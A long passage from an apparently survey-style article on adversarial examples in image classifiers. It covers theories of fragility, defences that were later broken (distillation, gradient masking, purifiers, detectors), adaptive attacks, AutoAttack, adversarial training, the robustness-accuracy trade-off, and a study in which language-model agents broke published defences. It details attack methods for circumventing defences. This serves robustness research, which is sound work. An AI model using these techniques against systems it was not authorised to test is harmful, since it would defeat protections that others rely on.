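However, both classifiers compress the input to a single number. They keep different numbers, and the robust classifier's number combines evidence from the whole input. Shafahi and colleagues proposed averaging each block of an enlarged digit back into one pixel, which also compresses the input and preserves robustness. Every CIFAR-10 classifier, including the most robust, reduces its input to ten scores. Compression alone doesn't make fragility necessary, so the argument needs a further assumption about what information the network discards.

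The comparison also assumes that the optimal classifier is much more robust than the network. If so, the result is about how far networks fall short of what is possible, and gives no reason to think robust classification is impossible. The result only shows how low a network's robustness can be, so other networks may be more robust.

Gao and colleagues report that their theory closely matches practically trained networks, including some for ImageNet. But this match doesn't show that other weights would be equally fragile. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average ℓ2 change needed to manipulate features from 0.38 to 1.61, while the number of input values and the ten classes stayed the same.

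### How much of image space does a network call "cat"?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with at least 90% confidence. They hypothesize that these manifolds have so many dimensions that they come close to every point in image space, so any picture of a dog lies near the "cat" manifold.

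To sample a set, they begin with an image of random noise, in which every colour value is independent. They then adjust the values along the gradient to raise the network's confidence in the class, and stop when it reaches 90%. From many such samples they calculate the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions and D is the number of colour values. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in every direction, it is D.

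For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. For CLIP, which matches images to text, the ratio was more than 135,000 on images with 150,528 values, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower ratios, down to about 250. Most samples looked like noise, but for a few classes in the most robust networks, the process turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. They conclude that networks can't become robust until their perceptual manifolds have as few dimensions as people's.

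### What the participation ratio measures

The word "dimension" is misleading here. A network's confidence varies continuously with the input, so if it is 95% confident about an image, it is more than 90% confident about every image close enough to that one, in all 3,072 directions. The set of images above 90% confidence therefore has full dimension in every network, robust or not. The same holds for people, who still see a cat after any slight change to a photograph of one. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, which are a tiny part of the images a person would call a cat.

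The ratio describes how the samples spread, which depends heavily on where they start. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its ratio is 3,072. A small adjustment to the noise is enough to make an ordinary, fragile network confident, so the finished sample is still almost the same noise, with a ratio close to 3,072. A robust network requires much larger changes to the image, which replace the noise with structure and lower the ratio.

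The researchers' controls fit this reading. For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters produced a set with the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and the distance from the starting image to the set shrank towards zero as the ratio rose. If the process started from photographs instead, a fragile network would change them only slightly, and the ratio would probably stay close to that of the photographs. The link between a high ratio and low robustness therefore comes partly from the method itself.

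The 90% confidence threshold is another problem, because ordinary networks reach it more easily than robust ones. Robust networks are typically 60–70% confident about images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Dividing all of a network's class scores by a constant greater than 1 before calculating probabilities would lower its confidence, so fewer inputs would reach the threshold, even though the network's answers and adversarial examples would stay the same.

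To support a causal link, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072. Even the smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, which is fourteen times the common ℓ2 budget. The model therefore explains why higher-dimensional manifolds are closer to a random point, but not why they are close enough for an invisible change to reach them.

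The 18 networks also don't show whether a lower participation ratio causes robustness. Adversarial training could make a network robust and lower its ratio as a side effect. Testing the hypothesis would require lowering the ratio in another way and checking whether the network became more robust.

The samples from the robust networks start far from any photograph, in a region the training data never covered, and some turn into recognisable animals. Training against small changes to real images has therefore altered how these networks respond to inputs quite unlike those images.

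### Is vulnerability the price of efficient encoding?

Superposition is the best candidate for an inherent cause of vulnerability. It lets a network represent as many features as a much larger one, and Gorton and Lewis conclude that if it is the primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between this capacity and robustness is unavoidable. Their toy networks suggest that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. After adversarial training, the networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, and vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs.

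In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, robust accuracy also rose with width, from 75.8% in two dimensions to 87.2% in five, with two classes per dimension in both cases. Wider layers could also relieve the crowding, though they would make the model larger. But Stevinson and colleagues expect larger networks to fill much of the extra room with more features, because tasks such as predicting text have a long tail of useful ones.

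The other accounts are more compatible with a remedy. A network can stop using non-robust features, and this lowers accuracy only if the robust features in photographs predict the label less well on their own. Sharpness-aware training removes many bugs, and earlier work that Crawford and colleagues cite found that it did not reduce clean accuracy. Compression makes a network vulnerable only when the network keeps a fragile summary of the input, and different training can change that summary.

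## Which defences have survived attack since 2013?

If vulnerability comes from how people train networks or how networks encode features, a better method might remove it. Hundreds of papers have proposed such methods, but *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers have shown don't work. Adversarial training is the main exception. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 is still about as robust as they first reported.

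### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, built a defence on the temperature of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's score for each class into a probability. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Dividing the scores first by a temperature T greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even.

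1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The softer labels were meant to produce a network whose output changes little when an image changes slightly. An attack that alters as few pixels as possible succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% of the time against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to the network's gradients shrinking by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

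In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and fooled the distilled network on 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested from both datasets.

Distillation had only prevented the older attacks from finding the errors. To match its training labels at a temperature of 100, the second network learns scores about 100 times as large as usual, and they stay that large when the temperature drops to 1. If the top score leads by 10, as it might in an ordinary network, the runner-up has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If it leads by 1,000, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't hold a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵,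 so the computer rounds this to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it can't make progress. Dividing the scores by 100 gives the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues a usable gradient without changing any of the network's answers.

The distilled networks were a little harder to fool than ordinary ones. When Carlini and Wagner aimed for whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, they needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary network. Both averages are below the commonly used limit of 0.5.

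### Gradient masking

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients that an attack uses but leaves the errors in place. To illustrate, suppose a classifier uses its single input x as its score and answers "dog" if x is above 0.5 and "cat" otherwise. A picture of a cat has x = 0.47, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.05. The slope of the score is 1, so an attack that follows the gradient raises x to 0.52 and changes the answer to "dog".

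Now suppose the defender rounds the score down to the nearest hundredth. The graph of the score becomes a staircase, flat on every step and with no defined slope at the edges, so an attack that follows the slope never moves. But an input of 0.52 still scores 0.52, and the classifier still wrongly calls it a dog. The attacker can find this error by comparing the scores at 0.47 and 0.49, which shows that the score rises with x.

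*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example, a network with very finely rounded scores, to show that a gradient-free attack can beat a gradient-based one.

Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defender's own results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
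- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows the cases with comparable figures. The attack budget is an ℓ∞ change of 0.031 (about 8/255), except for input transformations, which have an ℓ2 budget, and cascade adversarial training, which has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015.

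| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the defenders' attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
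| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value in the network's input with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the true encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with colour. The resulting direction was slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

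The defenders' own results contained one of the five signs. Images made to fool a different network lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the defenders' white-box attack left it at 80%.

Randomised defences mask gradients in another way. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was often misleading for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack on a larger set of random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

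### Purifying the image first

PixelDefend is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. It uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to replace the input with a more probable image within the perturbation budget. Calculating a gradient through this long procedure takes a lot of computation, and the gradient tends to vanish. But the purified image looks almost the same as the input, so Athalye and colleagues treated purification as if it did nothing when they calculated the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

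Defense-GAN replaces each input with the nearest image it can find among those its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues' attack on it succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits, but they also found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. A perfect search would return those images unchanged, so the defence resisted the other attacks only because its search was imperfect. The construction by Fawzi and colleagues has the same limit, since it can't repair a classifier that is fooled by small changes within the generator's range.

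More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. This process is both random and very long, so an attacker has to overcome both kinds of gradient masking at once. A high score against an attack that handles only one is weak evidence of robustness.

### Why the attack must fit the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the finished defence and designs the attack against it, limited only by the threat model. Testing a defence against fixed attacks is not enough, because the defender claims that no attack will work, and a single success disproves that claim. Combined defences need the same adaptive test. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several combinations of weak defences, including a group of detectors, were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

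According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers proposing defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and weakened every one using existing techniques, although most had already been tested against an attack described as adaptive. Often the defenders had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

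For three of the thirteen, the results on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 were as follows.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Why the earlier attack fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients were valid only very close to each image |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Needless logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable |
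| A new training loss (Max-Mahalanobis) | 24% | under 0.5% | The attack's loss did not suit the network's unusual scores |

The first of these defences is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the output jumps abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step of their attack.

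Another of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the class scores shift in an unusual way. Ordinary attacks are detectable because those that look for the smallest change stop just past the class boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back across it, and those that maximise the loss make the network abnormally confident. The detector's designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

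Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of a real photograph from another class. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of these images. When they also made the match hold under random noise, it caught none, which is below its false alarm rate on unaltered images.

Some claims were implausible even before other researchers attacked them. One defence for MNIST had a reported accuracy of over 75% against an attacker who could change 55 pixels by any amount, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. The defence compresses the image before classifying it, and its designers had attacked only the classifier, without the compression step. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked both together, the typical successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

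### What AutoAttack standardises

Many of these evaluations failed for mundane reasons, such as using too few steps or only one starting point. AutoAttack removes those choices by running the same four attacks on every model, with no settings for the evaluator to adjust, which also makes scores comparable between papers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts that when AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, tested apparently robust models, the accuracy of many dropped significantly. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard for vision models.

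However, a fixed set of attacks can't be adaptive. A staircase function stops AutoAttack's three gradient attacks, leaving only its black-box attack. None of the four is designed to match the scores of a real photograph, as the attack that defeated the detector did. The RobustBench leaderboard, run by Croce and colleagues, therefore accepts only models whose gradients are generally not zero, whose answers involve no randomness and which run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the defences that failed in 2018. For a defence outside the rules, a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness unless the defence has also survived an attack designed for it. Caution is warranted even for defences that meet the rules, because Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

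### Adversarial training

The 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 has held up. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% a year later, and Debenedetti and colleagues report 44% for the same network on RobustBench. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by about two percentage points, while a single re-evaluation lowered that of *k*-winners-take-all by nearly fifty.

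Adversarial training does not add anything to the network that would block gradients. Mądry and colleagues also ran all the tests for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues later listed. Many later methods build on Mądry and colleagues' work, and the best RobustBench score at 8/255 reached 71% by 2023.

The protection adversarial training gives depends on the attack used in training. Combining it with thermometer encoding or *k*-winners-take-all produced networks that were less robust than those with adversarial training alone. The added component weakened the training attack, so the network learnt to resist only weak attacks.

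Protection also weakens against larger attacks and against attacks unlike those used in training. The network of Mądry and colleagues is over 70% accurate at a budget of 0.015, but below 50% at 0.031 (8/255), the budget it trained on. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited robustness under other norms. For example, the common ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one colour value about sixteen times as much as any value changes in training at 0.031.

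Another weakness is *robust overfitting*, in which a network trained for a long time can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones. The usual precaution is to stop training early. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, regularly test their networks with a 40-step attack on a sample of test images and use the result to decide when to stop.

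### Can software break defences by itself?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each needs careful tuning to its target. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this with language model agents that can read files and write and run code. They searched almost all the papers posted to a large preprint archive over ten years and found 1,652 that might describe defences. From these they selected 211 distinct defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 papers. This gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

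An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. It worked through four stages, and the best single agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 real implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

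Twenty of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the defences are robust. The successes are not definitive breaks either, since the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings.

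The later conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Claudini* reports that agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms against language models. The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated already looks too strong, although human experts still have the better record on real code.

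### What repeated failure is evidence for

So many defences have failed that a high reported score for a new one probably reflects a flaw in its evaluation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour.

The same record is much weaker evidence about whether elimination is possible. A defence that masks gradients never removes the errors, so breaking it doesn't show that they were impossible to remove. Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they tested added no robustness, but they warned against concluding that the underlying ideas are worthless. A version of those ideas that passed a strong adaptive test might still help. A theorem whose assumptions real images satisfied would be stronger evidence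 for impossibility than many failures of this kind.

Survival is also hard to interpret. Most published defences have never faced an independent adaptive attack, and many probably never will, because their code is hard to run. Even when a defence withstands serious attempts, this shows only that known attackers fail to find most of its errors within a given budget. Adversarial training has withstood such attempts for years, but it has only made errors rarer.

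## Must robustness be paid for in clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy. If every robust classifier has to lose some clean accuracy, then eliminating adversarial examples means accepting a worse classifier for everyday use. But the loss might instead come from current training methods or too little data, in which case it could disappear with better methods or more data.

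### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for some data. In their task, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

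Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that uses the average almost always wrong. The same attacker can barely affect the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

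The theorem covers every classifier for this task and any budget of at least 2η. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

At 99% clean accuracy, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%.

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs, and the weak features usually contradict it there. A classifier with 1% error can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must side with the weak features on at least four fifths of them.
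2. The attacker reverses the weak features of every input. On 95% of inputs the strong feature is right, and after the attack these look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier therefore sides with the weak features on at least four fifths of them too. It is right on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%.

(On the other 5% of attacked inputs, all the evidence points to the wrong class. A classifier could get these right only by making many more errors on unaltered inputs.)

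A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 95% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 100% clean accuracy the limit is zero, and more training data would not change this.

However, the attack in this proof changes the best available answer as well as the classifier's. With the numbers above, someone who knew the exact distribution would typically put the odds at over three million to one that an attacked input belonged to the other class. By definition, an adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged.

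An example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) has the same weakness. Inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy has zero robust accuracy, because the attacker can always move an input into the other class. A classifier that labels every input positive has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

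Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that attacks on images are meant to be imperceptible, so people already classify the images both robustly and accurately. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this point, noting that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, training a model to resist attacks would stop it from using those patterns and lower its score. The disagreement is then about whether a photograph's robust features alone can identify its class as accurately as all its features together.

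### What TRADES trades

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes a mistake, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. For any classifier, the two add up to the robust error. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a natural error of 12.7% and, under a twenty-step attack, a boundary error of 41.5%, for a robust error of 54.2%. The sum doesn't imply that accuracy and robustness conflict, since the natural and boundary errors could both be zero.

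Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the original, so lowering it pushes the boundary away from the images. Standard adversarial training has only one term, which compares the output on the attacked image with the label. With TRADES, the trainer can choose the weight 1/λ to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a twenty-step attack:

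| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, gaining a point of robust accuracy means losing more clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rises by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost between weights of 0.1 and 1, but by only 0.7 points between 2 and 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

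These figures come from one network and one training method, so they don't show what other classifiers could do. TRADES is still widely used. *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with a weight of 6, and Bartoldson and colleagues used a weight of 5 to train a network that reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, both higher than in any row of the table.

### How far apart are the classes?

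If two classes overlapped, or came within 2ε of each other, no classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes are this close by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

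| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Images from different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, once a handful of duplicates and very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 in some colour value, while twice the budget is 16.

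Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change of up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. The proof relies on the gap between classes, much as Pal and colleagues' theorem does. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

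The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because the theorem covers all possible images, while the distances are between sampled ones. High-dimensional samples tend to be far apart even when their distributions overlap. For example, in a sample of 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by about 4 in some feature, far more than twice the attacker's budget, which is 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet no classifier for that task is both robust and highly accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

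### Why existence does not give learnability

Even if the classes are fully separated, the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, but a learner has only the cats in its training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning algorithm always reaches 100% clean accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

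In these tasks, the sign of one fragile feature gives the label, so a learner can be perfectly accurate using that sign alone. The label is also a function of the signs of several robust features, but that function differs from task to task. Once an attacker can flip the fragile feature's sign, the learner needs to know the function, but the training examples contain too little information about it. These tasks are a worst case, since the features of a photograph are presumably related to its label in a more regular way.

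Robust training on real images also has trouble generalising. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. The architecture could therefore represent a function that was accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but the function it learned did much worse on new images.

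Dropout, a standard technique for reducing overfitting, randomly switches off some of a network's values during training. Adding it to a TRADES network on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under a ten-step attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a TRADES weight of 6, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy therefore came from overfitting.

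### A loss that comes from too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that robust training can reduce accuracy even when the ideal classifier is perfectly accurate and robust and every training label is correct. In their simplest example, a learner predicts a number from three input values, and the correct answer is the first value plus the third. The learner sees one training example, (0, 0, 1), and picks the smallest weights that fit it, which are also (0, 0, 1). This gives the third value the right weight, but the first gets a weight of 0 instead of 1.

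Adding a second, correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with answer 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 1). The first weight has improved from 0 to ½, but the second, which was correct at 0, is now wrong. If the second input value has ten times the variance of the first in real data, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. In adversarial training, the added examples are the attacked images. The constraints they impose are correct, but with too few examples the learner can satisfy them in a way that causes errors elsewhere. Enough varied examples would determine all the weights and remove the error.

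On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Both findings may be right, because Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attackers, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

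Labels are expensive, so the proposed remedy, *robust self-training*, uses unlabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss on the original images and a loss on attacked versions.

For linear prediction without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method removes the trade-off completely. The new predictor has no more error on unaltered inputs than the ordinary one, and attacks don't increase its error. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, using a twenty-step attack with a budget of 8/255:

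| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy. They recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. But an ordinary network trained with the same extra images is still 4.6 points ahead of the adversarially trained one in clean accuracy.

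The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. With smaller perturbation budgets, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training set size. When the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them slightly, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### The gap in 2026

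Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset and budget. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy between robust models and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, using only the robust models for which Bunzel found such a match. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

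| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |

The most robust models trail the best ordinary ones by 4 to 21 points in clean accuracy. This gap overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and training data. Comparing models with the same architecture understates the loss, because many robust models trained on extra images, while the ordinary accuracies often come from older training recipes. That may be why two robust models score about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts.

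The gap has narrowed. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, despite methods that reweight the inputs, regularise the network's attention or reformulate the labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes another form of adversarial training to address it.

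### Mixing two classifiers

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the output probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary one, instead of training a single network to be both robust and accurate on clean inputs. Its clean accuracy, about 95.2%, is the highest of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison.

A simple weighted average shows why this can work. Suppose the ordinary network has a weight of 0.2 and the robust one 0.8. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 40% and "cat" 35%, while the ordinary network gives "cat" 99%. The average favours "cat" by 48% to about 32%. If an attacker alters another cat picture so that the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%, but the robust network still gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 25%, the average favours "cat" by 44% to 40%. With these weights, the ordinary network can never overturn a lead of more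 than 25 points in the robust network's output.

The mixture therefore gains clean accuracy where the robust network is unsure, but it can lose robustness there too, because an attacker who controls the ordinary network's output can overturn correct answers that the robust network favors only narrowly. The method relies on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and *MixedNUTS* transforms the networks' scores nonlinearly to make better use of this difference.

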